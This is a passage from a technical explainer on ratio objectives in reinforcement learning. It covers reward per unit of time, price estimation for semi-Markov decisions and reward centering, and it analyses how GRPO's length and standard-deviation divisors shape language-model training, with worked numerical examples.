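|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 | Bold | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.75 | Cautious | 4 |
| 4 | −12 | 0 | Cautious | 4 |

The cautious investment has the better Sharpe ratio, 2 against 1.

Each row of the table is a separate optimisation problem that standard algorithms still can't solve, because neither the squared mean nor the variance is a sum of rewards. The researchers rewrite the squared mean as the average squared return minus the variance, so only the variance remains difficult. They then replace the mean inside the variance with a fixed number m, which they call a pseudo mean. The squared distance (r − m)² depends only on the current step. Its average is smallest when m is the true mean, and it then equals the variance. The algorithm therefore has to search for the right m as well as the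 right policy and price. A policy with zero variance would cause a division by zero, so the researchers rule out such policies by assigning them a large variance.

### Reward per unit of time

The most common denominator of this kind is time. In a semi-Markov decision process, actions take different amounts of time, and the agent tries to maximise its long-run reward per unit of time. The price ρ* is the highest such rate the agent can achieve, so r − ρ*δ is an action's reward r minus the reward the agent would get on average by acting optimally for the action's duration δ.

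Subtracting a set amount for each unit of time can favor a different action from the one with the highest rate. Tian and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, constructed a situation in which a slow action earns 1.8 in 2 units of time and a fast one earns 1 in 1 unit. The fast action has the higher rate, 1 against 0.9. But if the agent earns only 0.5 per unit of time overall, the slow action is worth 1.8 − (2 × 0.5) = 0.8 and the fast one 1 − (1 × 0.5) = 0.5. The agent should take the slow action, because it would spend the time saved by the fast one in situations where it earns less.

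If every step takes the same time, δ is always 1 and the relative reward is r − ρ. Learning from these rewards is called average-reward learning because ρ, the amount subtracted at each step, is the average reward. It suits tasks that never end, where an undiscounted sum of the original rewards could grow forever.

*Reward Centering* (2024) applied the same subtraction to ordinary discounted learning in tasks that never end. In one example, a loop of three states gives a reward of 3 once per lap. With a discount factor of 0.99, the values of the states are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. Subtracting the average reward of 1 from the reward at each step changes these values to 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01, so the critic no longer has to learn the shared offset of 100. In a task where the agent accepted or rejected jobs for a set of servers, Q-learning at a discount factor of 0.999 learned values of about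 1,434 without centering and 0.5 with it. Performance got worse at high discount factors only without centering.

With centering, a wrong estimate of the average doesn't change the ranking of the actions, because an error of k shifts every value by the same amount, k/(1 − γ). But when actions take different amounts of time, an error of k in the price changes each action's reward by kδ. The rewards of long actions then shift more than those of short ones, which can change the ranking.

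### What a wrong price does

Tian and Yang's test problems include five options that show the effect clearly. The last column gives the prices at which each would have the highest relative reward if an agent had only these five to choose from:

| Option | Reward | Time | Reward per unit of time | Chosen at prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trap | 0.90 | 3.0 | 0.30 | below 0.18 |
| Decoy | 0.57 | 1.2 | 0.475 | 0.18 to 0.35 |
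| Best | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.35 to 0.725 |
| Fast | 0.21 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.725 to 0.84 |
| Skip | 0 | 0.35 | 0 | above 0.84 |

The right price for time is 0.5, but the agent makes the same choice if the price is up to 30% too low or 45% too high. Below that range, it picks slow actions with large rewards. Above it, the agent favors quick actions, and at a high enough price it does nothing.

An error in the price changes the comparison between two actions by the error times the difference in their durations. Tian and Yang use this to prove that the agent still chooses correctly if the error times the largest difference in duration is smaller than the action gap at the right price. For these five options, the gap is 0.03 and the durations differ by up to 2.65, so the theorem covers only errors below about 0.011. This limit is much stricter than necessary here because it allows for a second-best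 option with a very different duration from the best one. The second-best option here, the decoy, takes only 0.2 longer.

Skipping can also be the right choice. Tian and Yang's agents meet several situations in random order, and in the least rewarding one, every reward is 0.32 times its value in the table. Once the price is above about 0.27, an agent should skip that situation to reach a better one sooner.

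### Estimating the price during training

Tian and Yang wanted to train language models that write machine-learning programs, where a single action, running a script, can take many minutes. An agent could estimate its current rate by running its policy many times before each update, but that would be slow. A 2007 method by András György and colleagues estimates the best rate from past data, but it has to compare every possible policy. Even with 10 actions and 8 situations, there are 100 million policies.

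The Reward-rate Policy Gradient algorithm borrows from Dinkelbach's iteration. The language model writes a batch of scripts, and the system runs them and records each one's score r and running time δ. The system uses these records to estimate a price ρ, gives each script the reward r − ρδ, and updates the model with PPO. It then puts the recorded scripts with the highest relative rewards into the prompts for the next batch, and the model tries to improve them.

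Ideally, the new price would be the rate of the greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest relative reward at the current price. In practice, the algorithm fits a probability distribution to the recorded rewards and times, draws 1,000 possible rates from it and uses their 95th percentile as the new price. This tends to set the price high, which favours quicker actions. Older records count for less at each update.

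The main theorem describes how much error this scheme can tolerate. Suppose each new price is within a factor of 1 + c of the greedy policy's rate, and the longest action takes R times as long as the shortest. The price then eventually stays between

(1 − Rc/(1 + c))ρ* and (1 + c)ρ*

If the estimates have no error, the price reaches the right value, ρ*, in a finite number of steps. If they are within a factor of 1.1 of the true values and R = 3, the price ends up between 0.73 and 1.1 times ρ*. The lower limit is looser because a price slightly too high can make the agent choose hasty actions with a much lower rate, and the next price is then based on that rate.

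At R = 11, the same estimates give a lower limit of zero, which guarantees nothing. In the language-model experiments, recorded times could range from 0.1 to 600 seconds, so R could be 6,000. The lower limit would then be above zero only if the estimates were accurate to within about 0.02%. The theorem explains why the method can work, but it gives no useful lower limit for those experiments.

Tian and Yang also analysed natural policy gradient, which PPO approximates. An ordinary policy gradient multiplies each action's update by the action's current probability, so the probability of a good but rarely chosen action rises slowly. The natural gradient removes this factor. Tian and Yang proved that after k updates, the policy is the same as if every update had used the average of the k prices, so a single bad estimate has little effect. However, the guaranteed convergence is slow when actions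 differ in duration. If the longest action takes three times as long as the shortest, reducing the guaranteed error tenfold takes about 1,000 times as many updates.

Tian and Yang tested this version on artificial problems with 4 to 64 situations and 5 to 160 options in each, in 100 runs of 30,000 decisions. They measured regret, which is the reward the agent would have collected at the best rate in the time it used, minus the reward it did collect. Natural gradient had similar or lower regret than György and colleagues' method, and consistently lower regret than the ordinary policy gradient. György and colleagues' method worked only after Tian and Yang replaced its theoretical constants with tuned ones, and in the larger problems it could consider only a sample of 2,048 policies.

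### Results on machine-learning tasks

Tian and Yang ran the first large test on 22 tasks from MLE-Bench, a benchmark of past machine-learning competitions, using a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B. The baseline was the same model trained with the score alone as its reward. The prompts for both versions asked for efficient scripts.

A script that crashes on its first line earns nothing and takes almost no time, so its relative reward is close to zero. At the right price, working scripts also earn about zero on average, and many earn less, so crashing quickly would have been a good strategy. To prevent this, the researchers gave every failed script a reward of −10 and charged it for the full time limit, usually 600 seconds.

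At the end of a fixed time budget, the model trained on relative rewards scored 19.2% better than the baseline on average. This average covers 20 of the 22 tasks, excluding those with the largest and smallest improvements. In one task, identifying the author of a horror story, the baseline trained a large set of decision trees in 13 seconds. The model trained with a penalty on time used a simpler method that finished in 5 seconds and had a lower prediction error (0.469 against 0.727).

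The second test was the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 as quickly as possible on eight graphics processors. The agent proposed changes to a training script, and a more capable model implemented them. The baseline's reward was based on the time taken to reach the target loss, with a bonus for going below it. At the final time budget, the agent trained on relative rewards beat the target by a margin 85.7% larger than the baseline's. For example, if the baseline had ended 0.010 below the target, this agent would have ended 0.0186 below. The percentage compares these margins, not training speed or the loss itself. The result comes from two runs of ten training steps each.

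These results are encouraging for charging for time, since the MLE-Bench baseline's reward ignored time within the limit. They are weaker evidence for estimating the price. The MLE-Bench test didn't include an agent whose reward used a constant price chosen by hand, and such an agent might have done just as well. The NanoGPT baseline's reward did use such a price when a run reached the target, treating 20 seconds as worth 0.001 of loss, but the two rewards in that test also differed in how they treated runs that missed the target.

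### When the price moves too fast

Changing the price brings back part of the problem that fixing it solved. The value of a state is the expected remaining N minus the price ρ times the expected remaining D. If the robot expects to find 50 more rooms, raising the price from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the value of its state by 5, although nothing in the house has changed. The critic has to relearn its estimates after every change. If the price followed the robot's ratio at every step, the charge would again be F, and the reward would again depend on the robot's record.

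Rojas and Lee (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors*, found another source of instability in average-reward learning. Many algorithms adjust the estimated average reward using the critic's temporal-difference error. If an outcome is better than the critic expected, the algorithm raises both the critic's prediction and the estimated average. In the video game Breakout, this way of updating the average could make it diverge when the critic was a neural network.

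They traced the problem to two quantities that researchers had treated as the same. The first is the usual error, which is the target minus the prediction, and the second is how far the prediction actually moves after the update, divided by the learning rate. In a table the two are equal. In a linear function updated on one example at a time, the second equals the first multiplied by the squared length of the vector that describes the state and action. If that squared length is 4, the prediction moves four times as far as it would in a table with the same error. In deep networks the two quantities have no simple relation. The convergence proof for the table version relies on the actual movement, but the standard algorithm uses the usual error.

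The difference between the two distorts the estimated average. The algorithm subtracts that estimate from the next reward, and the distorted reward produces the next error, so the distortions add up over many updates. When Rojas and Lee used the actual movement instead, the estimate was much more stable from all three starting values they tried, and the agent scored better early in training. The standard update doesn't always fail, since a reward-centering agent in the game Pong remained stable with either quantity. Rojas and Lee also say that deep average-reward methods may have other sources of instability.

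Every step in these games took the same time, so a constant error in the average wouldn't have changed which action looked best. An unstable price would probably do more harm where steps differ in duration, since it could also change how the actions rank.

A designer can avoid this feedback by estimating the price from recorded rewards and times, as Tian and Yang did, and holding it constant for many episodes. In their artificial problems, they also stored each action's total reward and total time separately, so the agent could recalculate every relative reward from the old data at once when the price changed. A critic could similarly predict the remaining N and D separately, and both predictions would stay valid after a price change as long as the policy stayed the same.

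### Averaging rates with a harmonic mean

In *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs*, Shtossel, Shaham and colleagues (2026) propose estimating the price as the harmonic mean of the reward rates of single steps. An existing algorithm, SMART, divides the total reward since the start of training by the total time, so it adapts slowly when rewards or durations drift. Another, Relaxed-SMART, divides a moving average of the rewards by a moving average of the durations. Shtossel and colleagues argue that this gives the wrong rate when rewards and durations are related.

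The harmonic mean is the number of values divided by the sum of their reciprocals. It gives the correct average speed for a car that drives a fixed distance at 20 km/h and the same distance again at 40 km/h, which is 26.7 km/h. But it gives the wrong rate for an agent that earns 1 in one hour and 3 in the next. The agent earns 4 in two hours, or 2 per hour, while the harmonic mean is 2/(1 + 1/3) = 1.5.

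The car covers the same distance at each speed, but the agent earns different amounts in the same time. The harmonic mean weights each step equally, regardless of how much the agent earned in it, and can also be too high. A delivery robot that alternates between the short and long jobs delivers 13 parcels in 8 hours, or 1.63 per hour, but the harmonic mean of its rates is 1.71.

Shtossel and colleagues prove exactly when the two calculations agree. For positive rewards, with τ as the duration of a step, the harmonic mean equals total reward divided by total time if and only if

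Cov(r, τ/r) = 0

This holds when every step earns the same reward, as with the car's equal distances. Otherwise, the time per unit of reward must be uncorrelated with the size of the reward. Independence between rewards and durations isn't enough, contrary to what the paper suggests. The example with rewards of 1 and 3 shows this, since the duration was always one hour. That example also contradicts the claim that the method reduces to the ordinary average when every step takes one unit of time.

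The paper defines its goal as total reward divided by total time, so the harmonic mean gives the wrong price when the covariance isn't zero. Dividing the totals is correct however rewards and durations are related. If conditions drift, Relaxed-SMART's moving averages give the same ratio for recent steps.

The proposed algorithm nevertheless did well in the paper's experiments. In an artificial task, an agent chose repeatedly between action A, whose reward grew steadily while its duration stayed near 1, and action B, whose reward and duration both grew exponentially. A run succeeded if the agent learned to choose B. Across 400 combinations of learning rates at each of 30 difficulty levels, the harmonic version succeeded more often than both rivals at every level, and the rivals' success rates fell to zero about halfway through the difficulty range.

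In the harder settings, however, B became the better action only after each 1,000-step training episode had ended. In one setting that the paper plots, this happened at about step 4,500. The formulas give A about 50 per unit of time at step 1,000 and B about 3. Nothing in the training data could show that B would later overtake A. An agent that gave time too little weight would have picked B anyway, because B earned about 100 per action at that point and A only 50. This may explain the successes in the harder settings. The easier settings, where B took the lead during training, are better evidence that the method can follow a trend.

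The second experiment used minute-by-minute Bitcoin prices from 2012 to 2025, divided into 21 segments. When the duration of a trade was random, the harmonic version did no better than the others. When larger rewards took longer, it made the most total profit in most segments. But the researchers didn't compare profit per unit of time, so the result doesn't show that the harmonic mean estimated the rate more accurately or led to a better rate.

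## Length and spread as divisors in language model training

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for training language models, uses two divisors that are not part of the reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the method for mathematical problems. The model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Each answer is one episode, and the reward comes at the end, typically 1 if a program finds the answer correct and 0 if not.

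PPO would need a critic of about the same size as the language model. GRPO does without one. It samples a group of answers to the same question (64 in *DeepSeekMath*) and compares them with each other. Every token in an answer with reward R gets the same advantage:

A = (R − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

If two of eight answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation, or spread, is 0.43. Correct answers then have an advantage of 1.73, and wrong ones have an advantage of −0.58. The original version of GRPO also divides by each answer's length, because it averages the update over the answer's tokens.

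The algorithm computes both divisors after the answers are complete, so neither changes within an episode, and rewards don't shrink from one step to the next as the cleaning robot's do. The divisors scale the update rather than the reward, so a correct answer earns 1 however long it is. But because length varies between answers and spread varies between groups, some answers and some questions count for more than others in the update.

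### Dividing by length

Suppose two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, but one has 100 tokens and the other has 1,000. Dividing by length gives each token a weight of −0.01 in the short answer and −0.001 in the long one, so training penalises each token of the long answer a tenth as much. Among correct answers, the tokens of shorter ones get a larger boost.

This has the same effect as a ratio reward. If we hold the group's mean and spread fixed, the average update is the gradient of the expected value of A/L, where L is the length of the answer. The model's output determines L, much as the robot's actions determine how many rooms it finds.

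Whether the model gains by changing L depends on how well it can tell that an answer is going wrong. Suppose half the answers in a group are correct, so A is either 1 or −1. If answers of 100 and 1,000 tokens are both correct half the time, A/L averages zero at either length and training favours neither. But suppose the model has made a mistake and its chance of being correct has dropped to 0.1. A then averages −0.8, so A/L averages −0.008 if the model stops at 100 tokens and −0.0008 if it carries on to 1,000. If its chance of being correct is 0.9 instead, the average of A/L is higher if it stops at 100 tokens.

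*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) likewise argues that the bias matters little in GRPO, because the contributions of correct and wrong answers usually balance. It reports a stronger effect in GSPO, a variant that leaves out many more tokens because it limits updates one whole answer at a time.

Dividing by length can also make outputs too short. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) describes a vision model that has to mark many objects in crowded images. Early in training, its shorter outputs were more likely to have a positive advantage. Dividing by length gave their tokens extra weight, which pushed the model towards marking fewer objects. The researchers replaced the length with a constant.

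### Dr. GRPO

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, proposed removing both divisors. They suspected that the length divisor was partly why the answers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, kept getting longer during training. Others had often taken the longer answers as a sign that the model was learning to reason better.

Their version, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the spread. It also divides by a constant instead of the answer's length, such as the token budget (the maximum number of tokens allowed in an answer). The average update is then proportional to the gradient of the model's success rate.

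They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, with both methods on competition mathematics problems. With both methods, answers grew longer as the reward rose. With GRPO, answers kept growing even as the reward levelled off, while Dr. GRPO kept the length under control. On five benchmarks, wrong answers were much shorter after Dr. GRPO, and accuracy was about the same. Since the researchers removed both divisors at once, the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

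Figures for DeepSeek-R1-Zero itself give the length explanation less support. Before this training, the base model's wrong answers averaged 1,039 characters and its correct ones 621. Afterwards, the averages were 8,206 and 4,965. Wrong answers were about 1.7 times as long as correct ones both before and after, although the length divisor should have raised that ratio. These averages leave out answers that hit the length limit, so they could hide some increase.

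Liu and colleagues also report that a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Dr. GRPO solved 13 of the 30 problems (43.3%) in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The result also depends on other parts of the training recipe, such as the prompt format and training questions. They don't report the same recipe with ordinary GRPO, so the score is weak evidence of the divisors' effect.

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) changed the divisors separately while training a 1-billion-parameter model for 80 steps on grade-school mathematics. Standard GRPO reached 52.6% accuracy. Dr. GRPO reached 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs, a lead no larger than the difference between the runs. Replacing only the length divisor with a constant didn't beat standard GRPO in both runs. Any effect on accuracy was therefore too small to detect, though 80 steps may be too few for a gradual drift in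 length to matter.

The length divisor may have begun as a programming habit. Liu and colleagues found it in five open-source implementations of PPO, although they say PPO's objective has no such term. They suggest that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where every block of text has the same length and the divisor is therefore constant.

### Other ways to average over tokens

A designer can also divide by the total number of tokens in the group. *Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares this with the original method and proposes a third. The third method averages separately over all tokens in the correct answers and all tokens in the wrong answers, then weights each average by the number of answers in its set.

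Suppose a group has two correct answers, with 100 and 300 tokens, and two wrong ones, with 600 and 1,000. The table shows the weight of each token, multiplied by 1,000 and before multiplying by the advantage:

| Divisor | Correct, 100 | Correct, 300 | Wrong, 600 | Wrong, 1,000 | Wrong answers' share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each answer's length | 2.50 | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 50% |
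| Tokens in the group | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 80% |
| Balanced | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 50% |
| Budget of 1,000 per answer | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 80% |

Dividing by the group total or by the budget gives every token in this group the same weight, but the two methods differ between groups. If the answers to another question are five times as long, dividing by the group total gives each of their tokens a fifth of the weight of a token in this group, while dividing by the budget gives them the same weight. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, divides by the total for the whole batch, which gives tokens the same weight across all questions in a batch, but that total still varies from one update to the next.

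Huang and colleagues regard the 80% share as a bias because the longer set of answers dominates the update. But an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a long answer contributes more terms to the true gradient of the success rate. Balancing the two sets departs from that gradient. It may still make training more stable, and *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that Dr. GRPO's smaller biases come with noisier gradients.

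Huang and colleagues trained two models on two sets of mathematics problems, dividing by the spread in every case. The table gives the average accuracy on six benchmarks at the end of training, with the highest accuracy during training in brackets:

| Model and training set | Each answer's length | Tokens in the group | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 34.5% (35.8%) | 33.6% (36.0%) | 34.2% (36.3%) |
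| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 44.8% (49.5%) | 43.6% (48.8%) | 47.0% (49.3%) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 31.7% (34.1%) | 32.9% (35.4%) | 33.2% (34.2%) |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 46.1% (48.1%) | 43.5% (48.4%) | 46.4% (48.8%) |

Dividing by the total number of tokens in the group gave higher peak accuracy than dividing by each answer's length in three of the four cases, but lower final accuracy in three of the four. The balanced method had the best final accuracy in three cases. Most of the differences are small and the table has no error bars, so it is stronger evidence that no method is best in every case than that the balanced method is best overall.

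The comparison also leaves out division by a constant token budget. The main argument for this divisor is that it preserves the training objective, and Liu and colleagues' experiments suggest that it also helps keep wrong answers short. The size of the budget hardly matters with the Adam optimiser, which largely cancels constant factors in the gradient.

### Groups without any spread

If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, both the numerator and the spread are zero. Programs usually add a tiny number to the spread to avoid dividing by zero, so every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the update. Removing the division doesn't help, since the numerator is still zero.

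If the model solves a question with probability p, and its G answers are independent, the probability of such a group is

pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ

If the model solves a question 5% of the time, a group of eight answers has a 66% chance of giving no signal. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) applied the formula to 215,608 mathematics problems that a language model had attempted 64 times each. They found that 44% of the problems would give no signal with groups of eight, and 17% would still give none with groups of 64. The model had solved about 11% of the problems either every time or never, and at those success rates no group size would give a signal.

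A method called DAPO discards these groups and samples others. Another remedy gives correct answers a positive advantage and wrong ones a negative advantage, regardless of the rest of the group. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) compared this remedy with Dr. GRPO, using groups of eight. On grade-school problems, the remedy averaged 85.8% accuracy over five runs, and Dr. GRPO averaged 81.7% over seven. One run at 93.6% accounts for nearly half of that lead. On harder problems, Dr. GRPO did better, with 32.3% against 29.3%. So getting a signal from every group doesn't reliably produce a better model.

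### What the spread does to the update

Dividing by the spread doesn't give every question an equal influence. Suppose k of the G answers are correct, so the spread is σ = √(k(G − k))/G. Bay and Yearick prove that the update for that question is

σ × (average direction for correct answers − average direction for wrong answers)

where an answer's direction is the change in the model's parameters that makes that answer more probable. Without the division, the factor is σ² instead of σ. For a group of eight:

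| Correct answers | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Factor with division (σ) | Factor without (σ²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

An evenly split group has the largest factor with or without the division. It counts 1.5 times as much as a group with one correct answer when the division is applied, and 2.3 times as much when it isn't. The division therefore shifts weight towards questions that the model nearly always or hardly ever solves, which Liu and colleagues call a difficulty bias.

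The divisor, like a separate constant for each house, leaves the best answer to each question unchanged but affects how a shared network trades one question off against another. For very large groups, Dr. GRPO maximises the average success rate p over the questions, while GRPO maximises the average of 2·arcsin(√p), a result that Bay and Yearick credit to earlier work. Suppose an update would raise one question's success rate from 0.05 to 0.15 and lower another's from 0.55 to 0.43. The sum of the two success rates falls by 0.02, which lowers Dr. GRPO's objective, but the sum of the transformed values rises by about 0.10, which raises GRPO's.

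The shift is smaller with groups of realistic size. On the mathematics problems above, questions with success rates below 0.1 or above 0.9 receive 13.9% of the update without the division and would receive 24.7% with it if groups were very large. In a simulation with groups of eight, the division raised their share from 14.3% to 17.0%, because many of those questions produced groups with no spread.

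The same simulation followed 6,000 questions for 150 steps. GRPO raised the average success rate on the hardest quarter to 0.99, and Dr. GRPO raised it to 0.88. Each question had its own parameter, so the simulation couldn't show whether training on one question lowers success on others. Dividing by σ, which is never above 0.5, makes every update at least twice as large. If both methods used the same learning rate, part of GRPO's lead came from these larger updates.

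### Small differences at full size

Dividing by a small spread can also give a single answer a very large advantage. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Reward*, trained a model to judge which of two answers is better. Their starting algorithm divided by the spread of a whole batch instead of a group. Late in training, nearly all the model's judgements were correct. In a batch with 255 rewards of 1 and a single 0, the spread is only 0.062, so the one mistake has an advantage of about −16, compared with 0.06 for each correct judgement.

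A single wrong answer in a group of n answers has an advantage of −√(n − 1). That is about −2.6 in a group of eight and −7.9 in a group of 64, so small groups limit the problem.

Zhang and colleagues set any advantage outside the range from −3 to 3 to zero. Their training remained stable, while the original algorithm collapsed after about 150 steps, but they had also changed other parts of the algorithm. In the example, their filter would discard the only mistake in the batch and keep the 255 correct judgements. Limiting the advantage to −3 instead of setting it to zero would keep some of the information from the mistake.

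Dividing by the spread can also give a minor preference as much weight as the main goal. Some designers encourage brevity by multiplying the reward for a correct answer by a number slightly below 1 for each token. Suppose all four answers in a group are correct and earn 1.000, 0.999, 0.998 and 0.997 because of their lengths. Dividing by the spread gives them advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. In a group with two correct and two wrong answers and no length discount, the advantages are 1 and −1, so saving a few tokens counts about as much as getting the answer right.

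Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, avoided this by subtracting the mean without dividing, which in the example gives advantages between −0.0015 and 0.0015. Their model chose among three modes, from answering almost at once to reasoning at length, and the reward in the two shorter modes fell with every token. They also gave all tokens equal weight, because dividing by length would have weakened learning in the long mode, which handled the hardest problems. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the trained model used 41% fewer tokens than the original, with an accuracy of 78.2% compared with the original's 79.6%. These results come from the whole method, including its token limits and a term that kept all three modes in use.

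### The case for dividing by the spread

Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, argue that dividing by the spread sets a suitable step size for each question. They show that when a question's rewards vary little, its gradient also changes slowly as the parameters change, so a larger step is safe, and dividing by a small spread provides one. If the spread averages less than 0.4, GRPO has a better guaranteed learning speed than the same method without the division, assuming, among other things, exact gradients and no interference between questions. In one of their training runs, the average spread ended at about 0.19.

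They also tried dividing by the spread of the whole batch. A 1.5-billion-parameter model learned grade-school mathematics best with GRPO, which divides by each question's spread. All the methods did about equally well for the first 100 steps, but by step 300 GRPO was ahead of the version without division by about 3 percentage points on easier questions and 7 on harder ones. The lead later narrowed but didn't disappear.

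With a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve most of its training questions, the three methods' final results were too close to tell apart. Ge and colleagues expected this, because few questions still had any spread and those that did were similar. The optimiser was a form of Adam, so the smaller model's gains probably came from the balance between questions rather than from larger steps overall. This is the best evidence for the division, and it may explain why the short test in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* found so little difference.

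Dividing also helps when tasks have different reward scales. If rewards go up to 100 in one task and up to 1 in another, only subtracting the mean leaves advantages about a hundred times larger in the first task. Dividing by each group's spread puts them on the same scale.

It doesn't do this for several rewards within one task, because GRPO adds them up before dividing. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a model to use software tools, with a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. Without the division, the model improved on correctness but failed to learn the format. This is probably because when answers in a group differ only in format, their advantages are small compared with those in groups where answers differ in correctness. Dividing by the spread makes the advantages similar in size. The same amplification that exaggerated a few saved tokens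 therefore helps when the designer wants the model to learn the small difference.

The division loses information too. With two answers per group, total rewards of 0 and 1 give the same advantages as 0 and 2, although the answers in the second pair may differ in both correctness and format. *GDPO* keeps these cases distinct by dividing each reward by its own spread before adding them, and then divides by the spread of the whole batch. Over five runs, this gave better correctness and formatting than GRPO. With GDPO, a designer who chose the range from −3 to 3 to make correctness matter more would have to restore that priority with explicit weights.

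*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) found another side effect in tasks that reward a group for varied answers. Dividing by the spread shifted the probabilities at which training settles by up to 0.19, and the shift didn't grow or shrink steadily with group size.

### When the size of the reward matters

He and colleagues, whose model should answer only when its chance of being correct exceeds a target p, needed the size of the reward to affect the update. Their original penalty for a wrong answer rises from 1 at p = 0.5 to 9 at p = 0.9, and dividing by the spread hides this difference in any group with only two outcomes. If half the answers have one outcome and half the other, the advantages are:

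| Outcomes | Target p | Divided by spread | Mean subtracted only | Rewards multiplied by 1 − p, mean subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and wrong | 0.5 | ±1 | ±1 | ±0.50 |
| Correct and wrong | 0.9 | ±1 | ±5 | ±0.50 |
| Declined and wrong | 0.5 | ±1 | ±0.5 | ±0.25 |
| Declined and wrong | 0.9 | ±1 | ±4.5 | ±0.45 |
| Correct and declined | 0.5 | ±1 | ±0.5 | ±0.25 |
| Correct and declined | 0.9 | ±1 | ±0.5 | ±0.05 |

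Only groups with all three outcomes can keep some of the information about p after the division, and He and colleagues found that these groups were rare and became rarer during training. An earlier method that used the division produced a model that declined about equally often at every target, and the same thing happened when He and colleagues put the division back into their own method.

Without the division, the raw sizes of the rewards affected training, so the researchers phased in the factor 1 − p. The share of questions the model declined fluctuated sharply when they kept the original rewards throughout, and hardly differed between targets when they used the smaller rewards throughout. The division did not consistently change accuracy when the model had to answer every question, so in this task it mainly affected when the model declined.
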